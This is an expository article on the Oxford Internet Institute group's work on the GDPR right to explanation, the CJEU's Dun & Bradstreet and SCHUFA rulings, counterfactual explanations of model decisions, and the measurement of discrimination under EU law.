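# The Oxford Internet Institute's research on algorithmic accountability by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell

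## The programme and its argument that the GDPR gives no right to explanation

The Governance of Emerging Technologies research programme is based at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the machine learning specialist Chris Russell coordinate it. Their fields match the aims the institute sets out in *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, which are to establish what the law requires of a new technology, what more is ethically desirable, and what is technically feasible. The work has three themes. "Accountability and explainability" concerns whether people can understand automated systems and hold someone to account for them. "Data and inferences" concerns privacy when organisations deduce things about people from their data, and "bias and fairness" concerns discrimination.

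The Institute announced the programme on 16 December 2019 in a press release, *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies*. The programme began with four projects at the Institute, and the funders included the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy and the UK research council EPSRC. The release gave 2022 as the end date, but the programme's page lists January 2019 to December 2024.

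The papers that established the group's reputation predate the programme. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disputed a belief then common among journalists, researchers and public bodies that EU law would soon entitle people to learn why an algorithm had decided against them. Luciano Floridi is a philosopher who was then also at the Oxford Internet Institute. Russell joined Wachter and Mittelstadt later in 2017 for their work on counterfactual explanations.

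### The provisions in dispute

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It gives rights to the "data subject", the person whose data an organisation processes, and puts duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Four of its articles are relevant to whether it gives a right to explanation.

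Article 22 gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is an online lender rejecting an application with no human involved. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) obliges the controller to let the person, at least, obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

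Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the controller, in the same words, to disclose that it uses Article 22 decision-making, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to state "the significance and the envisaged consequences" for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15 when the person asks for access.

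None of the four articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which repeats the three safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a fourth, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". This placement is central to the dispute because only the articles are binding. Recitals guide how the articles are interpreted, and the EU's Court of Justice held in a 1989 case, *Casa Fleischhandels*, that a recital may clarify a rule but cannot itself constitute one.

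### Two distinctions and three legal bases

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two other researchers at Oxford, wrote in a short paper for a technical audience that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation. The UK's data protection regulator and a House of Commons committee soon described the law in similar terms. Wachter and colleagues had posted a reply online by January 2017, well before a journal published it.

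Wachter and colleagues first distinguish explanations by subject and by timing. An explanation can cover how a system works in general, including what kinds of data it uses, how its decision tree is built and what its scores are for. Or it can cover one decision, such as why an applicant got her score, from which of her data and with what weights. A controller can give an explanation before the decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post). An ex ante explanation can only describe the system, because there is no decision to explain yet. A credit agency can tell an applicant in advance that it looks at income and payment history and that lenders use the score to set interest rates, but it can't tell her how her payment history affected her score until it has scored her. They allow an exception for simple models that the controller discloses in full, since an applicant could then work out her result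 beforehand.

On this reading, Goodman and Flaxman had popularised the idea of a right to an ex post explanation of a specific decision. The rest of the paper examines three possible legal bases for that right in the GDPR.

The first is the list of safeguards in Article 22(3), which does not mention explanation. Recital 71 does, but a recital cannot create a right. A defender of the right could answer that the article says "at least" and so leaves room for more safeguards. Wachter and colleagues reply partly on principle that a regulator should not fine a company for breaching a duty that no binding text clearly states. Their stronger evidence is the drafting history. The Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. The European Parliament's version put one into the binding article, then numbered 20. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted it in a recital,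 and the final text followed the Council. On this account, the legislators considered a binding right to explanation and rejected it.

Goodman and Flaxman had also relied on the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14. The objection is that a controller must give this notice around the time it obtains the data, before it has made any decision, when it can only describe the system. The two articles also refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to the safeguards in paragraph 3, so the text does not connect the duty to inform with the right to contest.

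The right of access in Article 15 is harder to dismiss, because a person can use it at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues rely on the article's wording. "Envisaged consequences" refers to the future and makes little sense as a description of a decision already taken. The German text uses a phrase meaning "intended effects" (*angestrebte Auswirkungen*), which suggests the purpose of a system. Since Article 15 repeats Articles 13 and 14 word for word, it should also have the same content.

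They then turn to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, which already gave people a right to know the "logic involved". Member states had read it narrowly. French and British law required controllers to name the factors behind a decision but not their exact weights. Germany had enacted a separate right to have an unfavourable decision explained, which would have been pointless if the right of access already included it. In 2014 the German Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, keep its scoring formula secret. Austria's data protection commission, however, had once suggested a broader reading, in which the logic included the criteria and their weighting, subject to trade secrets.

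The paper argues that the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed", which lets them learn that a controller uses automated decision-making and roughly how the system works.

The paper's title is blunter than its text, which describes four ways a right to explanation might still arise. Wachter and colleagues consider two of them the most plausible. Courts might hold that the right to contest a decision is meaningless if the person cannot understand the decision, or they might interpret the right of access as including a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues rate the second "plausible (but unlikely)". Their first recommendation is to write a right to explanation into Article 22(3), and another is to have trusted outsiders audit systems whose workings are protected as trade secrets.

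They also warned that any future right would apply only to decisions that Article 22 covers. Their main concern was the word "solely". If a human signs off on what the machine proposes, the controller can say that the decision was not solely automated and so avoid the duty to give information about its logic. In the German SCHUFA case, for example, the court found no automated decision because the score had only prepared a choice that a human made.

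### The replies

In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) accepted that Article 22 does not itself contain the right, but found it in Articles 13 to 15. They argued that information about the logic of a decision must be meaningful to the data subject, who is probably not an engineer. The test should be functional, based on whether the information lets her do something, such as contest the decision or judge whether she has a discrimination claim. On this view, any information that passes the test is an explanation, whatever it is called.

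Their objection to the two distinctions is partly technical. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same input gives the same output. Someone who has a full explanation of the system and knows her own data can therefore explain her own case, in principle even before the controller issues the decision. If that is right, the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision fails, and the timing of an explanation no longer limits what it can cover.

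The point holds for full explanations, but nobody in the debate thought that the GDPR required those. A partial explanation can easily describe a system without explaining an individual decision. If a lender lists income, address and payment history as its factors, the list may be accurate, but a rejected applicant still does not know which of them led to her rejection. Selbst and Powles considered this case too and answered that such a list is not meaningful. The disagreement is therefore about how much the word "meaningful" requires. The 2017 paper contains surprisingly little on this question, given how closely it examines the surrounding words.

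Selbst and Powles also argued that negotiators drop proposals for many reasons, so the loss of the Parliament's amendment is weaker evidence than it seems. They thought the title was dangerous because the first company to face a claim under these articles would cite it to a judge. They called the paper's handling of the phrase "irresponsible", which is strong language for a law journal and a little unfair to authors who wanted the right enacted.

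Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, mostly agreed with Wachter and colleagues on the law and doubted that a right to explanation was worth pursuing. Edwards and Veale observe that in many of the scandals that had set off the debate, the victim wanted the action undone or never taken. When Mario Costeja González took Google to court over search results about an old, long-repaid debt, he wanted the link removed and showed no interest in why the algorithm ranked it so high. Systems that significantly affect people's lives also tend to advise a human decision-maker, which takes them outside Article 22. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right to information that changes little for them. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to erasure and the impact assessments that controllers must carry out before risky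 processing.

### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The question reached the EU Court of Justice after an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind it, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this breached Article 15. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, declined because it considered that the agency had already told her enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

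The CJEU answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It reasoned, in paragraphs 55 to 61, that the main purpose of the information right in Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to put their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court cited Recital 71 and concluded, in paragraph 57, that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation". That right covers both the functioning of the mechanism and the result of the decision.

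The Court said the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The controller must still give an explanation when the system is complex. The Court added, in paragraph 62, that a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

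The CJEU reached a compromise on trade secrets. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access where a business secret was at stake.

### What the ruling leaves of the 2017 argument

The main conclusion no longer holds. Wachter and colleagues held that the right of access covers how a system works but not why it reached a particular decision; paragraph 57 of the judgment covers both. The Court also did not accept the inference from "envisaged consequences". It treated those consequences as a separate item of information and gave "logic involved" a broad meaning of its own. The formal answer at the end of the judgment is more guarded than paragraph 57. It refers to explaining the procedure and principles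 applied to a person's data "with a view to obtaining a specific result", and does not repeat the phrase about a genuine right. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU nonetheless says that a data subject is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about them was taken.

The argument about safeguards held up better. The Court did not find a right to explanation in Article 22(3), and it used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, as the 2017 paper said a court may do. But the paper misjudged where that interpretation would lead. It treated the recital mainly as evidence of what the legislators had kept out of Article 22, and paid less attention to how the recital could help interpret Article 15. The Court also said that Articles 13 to 15 form a whole, but it did not need to decide what a controller must disclose before any decision exists, so the paper's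 point about timing still stands for notices given in advance.

The Court combined the two routes that the paper had thought most plausible. It placed the right in Article 15, as in the scenario that the authors called unlikely, and justified it by the need to contest decisions. The choice of article affects which decisions are covered. Wachter and colleagues had pointed out that a right drawn from Article 22(3) would miss decisions that national law authorises, because the safeguards listed there do not extend to them. The information duty in Article 15 does cover those decisions.

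Their warning about scope has held up best, though the law has changed since they made it. The CJEU's ruling addressed automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1), so a person whose case falls outside that definition cannot rely on it. Some lawyers think the information right itself reaches further, which the judgment leaves open. Edwards, in the slides *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?*, points to the words "at least in" those cases and doubts that Article 15 is limited to decisions covered by Article 22.

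The Court of Justice had already widened the definition of an automated decision on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. The case arose from another complaint about SCHUFA, by a person whom a lender had refused after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued, as Wachter and colleagues had foreseen, that it only calculates scores and the lender decides. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would not owe the applicant any information about the logic, and the lender would not have that information. The judges also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects. This settled an ambiguity that Wachter and colleagues had discussed for several pages in their 2017 paper, in favour of the reading they had recommended.

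Without that ruling CK would have had a much weaker case, since Dun & Bradstreet could have said that the phone company made the decision. The Court of Justice had suspended her case until the SCHUFA judgment was out. The loophole is narrower now, but a decision still falls outside Article 22 if a human gives real weight to other evidence, or if officials use a score as one input among several. National courts must decide, as a question of fact, how often a lender must follow the score before it "draws strongly" on it.

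### How much an explanation must reveal

A person who wins an explanation may still be unable to check it. The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these she could have tested whether the agency's account was true, which mattered because that account conflicted with the phone company's refusal. The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule, had partly supported this, saying that the information should let a person verify objectively that the method described leads to the result. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, noted in a comment on that opinion that it would be hard to combine such a test with the demand for short, plain explanations.

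The judges required the agency to explain how it had actually assessed CK, but they did not adopt the verification test, and they left any check on protected material to the authority or the court. The academic comment *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the outcome "a Pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest automated decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. That seems too pessimistic about someone in CK's position, who had asked for reasons and received a misleading score. The worry is reasonable for systems whose flaws show up only across many decisions, as discrimination often does, because an explanation of one refusal gives the applicant nothing to compare it with.

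## Counterfactual explanations: how they work and where they fail

More than seven years before the Court ruled on CK's case, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a kind of explanation that does not disclose the formula behind a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused her a loan because her annual income is £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The second statement is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision.

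The paper sets three practical aims for an explanation. It should help the applicant understand why the lender refused her, give her grounds to contest the refusal, and show her what to change before she applies again. In the loan example, she learns that her income was decisive. If the lender recorded it wrongly, she can contest the decision without checking everything the lender holds on her, which may run to tens of thousands of items. If the figure is right, she can judge whether a pay rise would make it worth reapplying.

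A counterfactual explanation does not require an account of the model's internals. A neural network can have millions of parameters, and a lay person could do little with a description of them. A counterfactual describes how the output depends on facts outside the model. The idea comes from analytic philosophy, where some theories of knowledge depend on what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. In the paper's version, q explains a person's belief in p if she would not believe p were q false. The explanation describes only the believer. If a woman trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains her trust, whether or not Capricorns are honest. Similarly, a counterfactual can be true of a credit model that has learned something false about the world.

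The explanations were to be "unconditional". A controller would give one to anyone who asked, whether or not the decision was favourable or involved a human, and however small its effects. This avoided the narrow scope of Article 22. It also made the scheme voluntary, because the group still held that the GDPR did not require explanations of individual decisions.

### How the search works

To find a counterfactual, a computer solves this problem:

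arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data and x′ is the altered data the search must find. The model gives the altered data the score f(x′), and y′ is the score she needs. The first term is the squared gap between these scores, so it is zero when f(x′) equals y′. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The weight λ sets how much missing the target score counts relative to changing the data.

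When λ is small, the best x′ lies close to x and barely changes the score. The program solves for x′, raises λ if the score is still too far from the target, and solves again. Each increase in λ raises the penalty for missing the target, until only solutions that score close enough to it can be the best. Among those, the distance term selects the one nearest to x.

Searching for a counterfactual is nearly the same calculation as training a model, except that the optimiser adjusts the input data and keeps the model's weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model could also run the search. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. They therefore ran it several times from different random starting values and kept the best result, and they suggested offering the other results as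 alternative explanations. The applicant can receive an explanation without seeing inside the model, but whoever runs the search needs access to it.

The method resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. One such technique, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, and the paper calls this "a counterfactual by a different name". But adversarial attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels, which would be useless as an explanation. The altered images also seem to fall slightly outside the range of real images, whereas an explanation has to describe a person who could exist. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore warned that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for images and similarly complex data.

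### What counts as a small change

The first version of the paper, posted online in 2017, tested the method on data about American law students. A small neural network predicted each student's first-year average from race, previous grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. The method then searched for changes to these inputs that would make the predicted score 0, which is exactly average.

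At first it returned impossible values for race, such as −0.65 and 2.02, although the variable can only be 0 or 1. The authors then ran the search once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, and kept the nearer solution. These are the results for three of the students:

| Predicted score | Real exam score and GPA | Counterfactual, plain Euclidean distance | Counterfactual, scaled by standard deviation |
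|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | 30.5 and 3.3 | 31.2 and 4.4 | 33.0 and 3.3 |
| 0.26 | 36 and 3.9 | 38.2 and 1.2 | 32.3 and 3.8 |
| 0.11 | 36 and 2.6 | 35.4 and 1.8 | 34.1 and 2.6 |

With plain Euclidean distance, the first student would need a GPA of 4.4, though the usual American scale stops at 4.0. The second student is above average, so the search looks for changes that would lower the prediction, and it returns a better exam score and a very low GPA.

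The units cause this result, because plain Euclidean distance treats one grade point as equal to one exam point, although exam scores vary over a much wider range. The first student's change has a length of √(0.7² + 1.1²), or about 1.3. Gaining 2.5 exam points with the same GPA has a length of 2.5, so the method selects the first change. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation reverses the order. If the standard deviations were 5 exam points and 0.4 grade points, for example, the two lengths would be about 2.8 and 0.5. Both answers are true of the model, but which one the student receives depends on a setting she never sees.

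The authors had changed the distance again by the time the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* in 2018. The final results in that version use the Manhattan distance, weighted by the inverse of the median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the typical distance of variable k's values from their median, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Manhattan distance adds up the changes without squaring them, so spreading the same total change over many variables doesn't reduce the distance. The resulting explanations usually involve only one or two variables.

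The published paper also uses this distance for a network that estimates diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The search looked for values that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. One woman would have had that score with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, and another with a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. A doctor could read these explanations out in a few seconds, but a patient cannot directly set her insulin level.

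The changes to the law-school results matter more. All four students in the first version had race coded as 0, which stands for white in the published version, and none of the final counterfactuals altered it. The published version adds two Black students, and for both of them the nearest counterfactual changes race as well as the exam score. One would have had an average prediction if she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is strong evidence that the model uses race, and she could use it to contest the decision. The white students in the same table would learn only about their exam scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accept that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

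### Explanations and simplified models

The usual alternative was to approximate a complex model with a simple one, either everywhere or around a single decision. An appendix to the 2017 paper illustrates the difficulty with this approach by fitting straight lines to a curve of one variable. The lines slope up or down depending on how wide a stretch of the curve they have to fit, and one predicted a score of −10 where the true score was 91.5.

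In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare these approximations to scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but becomes inaccurate at very small or very large scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know its limits, but a rejected applicant does not know where a simplified credit model stops being accurate. The three researchers also draw on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that good everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and interactive. Such explanations show why one thing happened rather than another, focus on a few causes, and let the listener ask further questions.

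A counterfactual explanation is contrastive and selective by design, but it is not interactive if it arrives as one sentence in a refusal letter. It also shares a weakness with the approximations, because the recipient will naturally generalise from it even though it is accurate about only one alternative.

### Advice that people cannot follow

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, made the fullest case against relying on these explanations. They argue mainly that people cannot edit their data directly and have to act in the world to change it. Suppose a lender that considers income and length of employment tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If she gets the money by changing jobs, her length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise in her present job,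 her income and length of employment both increase, so a smaller raise might be enough.

Wachter and colleagues admit that their method makes "naive assumptions" that variables are independent. They argue that causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people, and that a person checking their own file for mistakes does not need one, because an error in recorded income need not come with an error in recorded job. They also point out that a counterfactual can change income and career together. Their argument works well for contesting a decision, but much less well for getting a different decision next time. They concede that unexpected links between variables may undermine counterfactuals as guides to future behaviour.

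Later researchers on "algorithmic recourse", the study of how people can reverse a model's decision about them, have tried to exclude changes that a person cannot make. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all such constraints in advance. The same change can also be harder for one person than for another, and the distance function doesn't account for this because its scale comes from the training data. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, while a competitor's data might put it at $10,000, regardless of how hard either change would be for the applicant.

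Applicants may also overshoot the change a counterfactual suggests. A model might favour people with two to four years in their current job and mark them down after five, but the applicant would assume that longer is better. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the same point with an applicant whose account balance is too low. Her intuitive reading of the counterfactual can be wrong if the model is complex, because approval at one balance does not guarantee approval at a slightly different or higher one.

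The lender may also retrain the model while she is saving. In their 2017 paper, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested that companies could freeze the model for her, or agree by contract to approve her if she met the stated terms within a set period. This is the most practical of their replies and would solve the problem, but it would expose lenders to losses if the economy worsened in the meantime, so few are likely to offer it unless the law requires them to.

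### Who chooses the explanation

Most refusals have many valid counterfactuals, so somebody has to select which to give. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows formally that some types of counterfactual are concise but do not exist for every decision, while others always exist but can be very numerous.

The company usually chooses which counterfactual to give, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives it a new power over the applicant. For instance, a lender that explains how to qualify for a loan must decide which interest rate to assume, and could choose the one that earns it the most. Even a well-meaning lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to choose well. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices.

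Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people a diverse set of counterfactuals so that they could pick the one that suits them. But enough counterfactuals would let someone reconstruct the model. In their 2017 paper, they assume "reasonable limitations" on the number to protect trade secrets, which gives the company back some of the choice over which ones people see. Barocas and colleagues want companies at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

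A dishonest company could deliberately train an unfair model whose explanations look fair to an auditor. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this by exploiting the local minima described above. For the real data of men and women, the search returned changes of similar average size. After a small, deliberate alteration to the data of the favoured group, such as adding half a year to a man's age, it found a much easier route to approval. In experiments on loan and violent crime data, the changes required of the favoured group became 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of model accuracy. The attack worked on four methods of generating explanations, including the one from the 2017 paper.

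Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise to the starting point, searching over fewer variables and using simpler models all made the explanations more robust. The random restarts in the original paper resemble the added noise, but they were meant to find better solutions. An applicant cannot tell whether the company used any of these protections.

### Tests with users

For years researchers mostly assumed that counterfactuals help people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing new ways to generate counterfactuals tested them with users. In the paper's own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative value for each variable, and another saw counterfactuals with ranges of values. A control group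 saw no explanation.

Ranges improved estimates significantly, but ordinary counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079). Ranges also made people rely on the AI more often when those people had all the information about the house. The paper calls ranges clearly superior, which is too strong, because differences between types of explanation were not significant. No explanation made people better at predicting what the model would do, an ability closer to what a rejected applicant needs.

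Two other studies question whether the nearest counterfactual is the best one. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven standard metrics, including how far the data moved and how many variables changed. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, although the study was only large enough to detect strong ones reliably. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites earlier work in which users found counterfactuals unrealistic or undesirable when they were optimised to make small changes to few variables. It then describes a two-day study of 41 people in credit scenarios and proposes a model of users' choices that considers whether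 a change is acceptable as well as how large it is.

In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw only the AI's output. They also understood their explanations less well than people who saw which features mattered, although six participants found counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

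These experiments are small, and none followed people whom a real lender had refused. They still weaken the 2017 paper's claim that counterfactuals are "easily digestible". But they provide little evidence on whether counterfactuals help people find mistakes in their files, which is the strongest argument for using them.

### Paragraph 62 of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The idea now has some support in law. In paragraph 62 of its judgment, the European Court of Justice let the national court accept a statement of how far different data would have changed CK's result, but did not require one. Nor did it require such a statement to identify the smallest change, so a company could perhaps comply by showing the effect of several changes, even if none would have reversed the decision.

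The judgment does not cite the Oxford group. Nearby, in paragraph 60, the Court relies on guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's former body of data protection authorities. The Court's idea clearly resembles the 2017 proposal, but nothing in the judgment shows that it came from there.

A single counterfactual may also fail to meet the Court's requirement that the person be able to tell which of her data the system used. A counterfactual that mentions only her income would omit her age and address, even if the score depended on both.

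In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer, two professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, read paragraph 62 as pointing to counterfactual explanations. They see why these appeal to companies, since one explanation rarely reveals a whole model. But they are worried because the Court also denied consumers the underlying formula. If only the scoring company can generate explanations, it can choose those that make its decisions look best, and neither the consumer nor an outside expert can easily check them. They propose a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that would inspect the model directly and produce standard explanations on request.

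The 2017 paper had similarly suggested an interface through which individuals or trusted auditors could request counterfactuals, along with archived copies of the models that made the decisions. The Frankfurt proposal is safer because the company would no longer produce the explanations. The intermediary would still have to choose a distance function, but it could publish its choice and apply the same one to every lender.

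## Fairness metrics and EU non-discrimination law

An explanation of one refusal rarely exposes discrimination. The counterfactuals for the Black law students exposed it because the model had race as an input, but a model without that input can still disadvantage a group through data that correlate with race. That disadvantage then appears only in statistics covering many decisions. Computer scientists have proposed many such statistics, called fairness metrics, which compare how a model treats different groups. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020; journal version 2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell asked whether any of these metrics measures what EU law prohibits.

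### How a claimant proves discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. Lufthansa, for instance, hired only pilots taller than 1.65 metres. The rule didn't mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men. Wachter and colleagues expect most discrimination by algorithms to be indirect, because models easily pick up proxies for protected characteristics.

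Four EU directives set minimum standards for non-discrimination, but their coverage is uneven. The rules on race cover work, welfare, education, and goods and services. The rules on sex cover work and most goods and services, but not education or advertising. The rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work. The directives therefore cover a lending model that disadvantages women but not one that disadvantages older people, although national law may go further.

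A claimant must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. This establishes a prima facie case, so the court presumes discrimination unless the defendant rebuts it. The defendant can deny that the outcome is linked to the protected characteristic. In an indirect discrimination case, it can also accept the disparity and justify it by showing that the rule pursues a legitimate aim through necessary and proportionate means. A fire service could defend physical requirements this way, even if fewer women meet them.

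### Why judges decide case by case

The directives leave most of the important terms open, and courts interpret them based on the facts of each case. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and regard it as a deliberate feature of the law.

A court must first decide whom to compare, which depends on how far the disputed rule reaches. The EU Court of Justice rejected statistics on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany, but it relied on Bavarian figures when a rule covered only Bavaria's civil service. For a job that a multinational advertises online, the relevant population might be everyone who could have seen the advert, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants, and each choice can produce a different disparity.

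Defining the protected group can be just as difficult. In *Jyske Finans*, a man challenged a rule requiring car-loan applicants born outside the EU to provide extra identification. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself indicate ethnic origin. In *Parris*, a man sought a survivor's pension for his civil partner, but the scheme required couples to have registered before the member turned 60. He could not legally have registered by that age. The Court refused to consider age and sexual orientation in combination because it found no discrimination on either ground alone.

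EU law sets no fixed threshold for how large a gap must be to establish prima facie discrimination. The Court has found it where women made up 80%, 87% and 87.9% of the people affected, while one Advocate General thought that 60% would probably be too low. A smaller gap may be enough if it has persisted for years. Judges do not always need statistics. When a German state gave priority to job applicants who had done military service, the Court found that this disadvantaged women because only men had to serve.

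That kind of common sense works less well with algorithms. A woman who sees male colleagues promoted ahead of her has a reason to complain, but she cannot know about a job advert that a platform never showed her. Judges also have little intuition about whether browsing history correlates with ethnicity. A Hungarian authority found indirect discrimination in a public housing system by examining its policies one at a time, but no one can examine a model this way if its parts do not work separately.

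The paper therefore calls for more statistical evidence but opposes automatic verdicts. Developers who fixed a threshold in code would be making a decision that belongs to courts and legislatures. This argument is persuasive about who has the authority to decide, but it doesn't show that legislators could never set a threshold. The paper itself mentions a US rule of thumb for disparities in employment, the "four-fifths rule".

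### The comparison the Court prefers

The Court of Justice has described its preferred way for judges to compare groups, which Wachter and colleagues call its "gold standard". In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. It said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men able and unable to meet the requirement with the same proportions for women.

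The judges then cited only the people who qualified, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women, and thought the difference too small. The difference looks worse when measured by those who did not qualify, 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, because women were 38% more likely to lose the protection.

In other cases the Court has looked only at the people a rule harmed and asked whether most of them were women. The paper calls this test "negative dominance". It works fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 Black employees. The company would pass the test if it also harmed 10 white employees, because Black employees would then no longer be a majority of those harmed.

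The alternative is demographic disparity, a group's share of the rejected minus its share of the accepted. A positive figure means the group is over-represented among the rejected, however small the group is. The paper recommends that courts adopt this comparison.

### Conditional demographic disparity

A raw disparity may have an acceptable cause, so the paper proposes a refinement, conditional demographic disparity (CDD). The computer scientists Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders had published the underlying test in 2013. An analyst divides people into subgroups that share a relevant trait, calculates the disparity in each subgroup, and averages the results by subgroup size:

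CDD = Σ (nᵢ / n) × (Dᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of people in subgroup i and n is the total number. Dᵢ is the protected group's share of the people rejected in that subgroup, and Aᵢ is its share of those accepted.

In this invented example, an employer recruits through two streams:

| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women's share of the rejected | Women's share of the accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
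| Stream A | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Stream B | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Both streams | 32 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |

Overall, women have a disparity of 36 points. Within each stream, women and men have the same chance of acceptance, 80% in A and 20% in B, so CDD is zero. The whole gap arises because most women applied to B, which rejects most applicants.

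Admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, which statisticians have discussed since 1975, show a similar pattern. Wachter and colleagues recalculated them for six departments. Women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, a disparity of 14 points. After accounting for department, women's shares are 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted, so conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is −2 points, slightly in women's favour. The negative dominance test would not have detected even the original gap, because women were less than half of those rejected.

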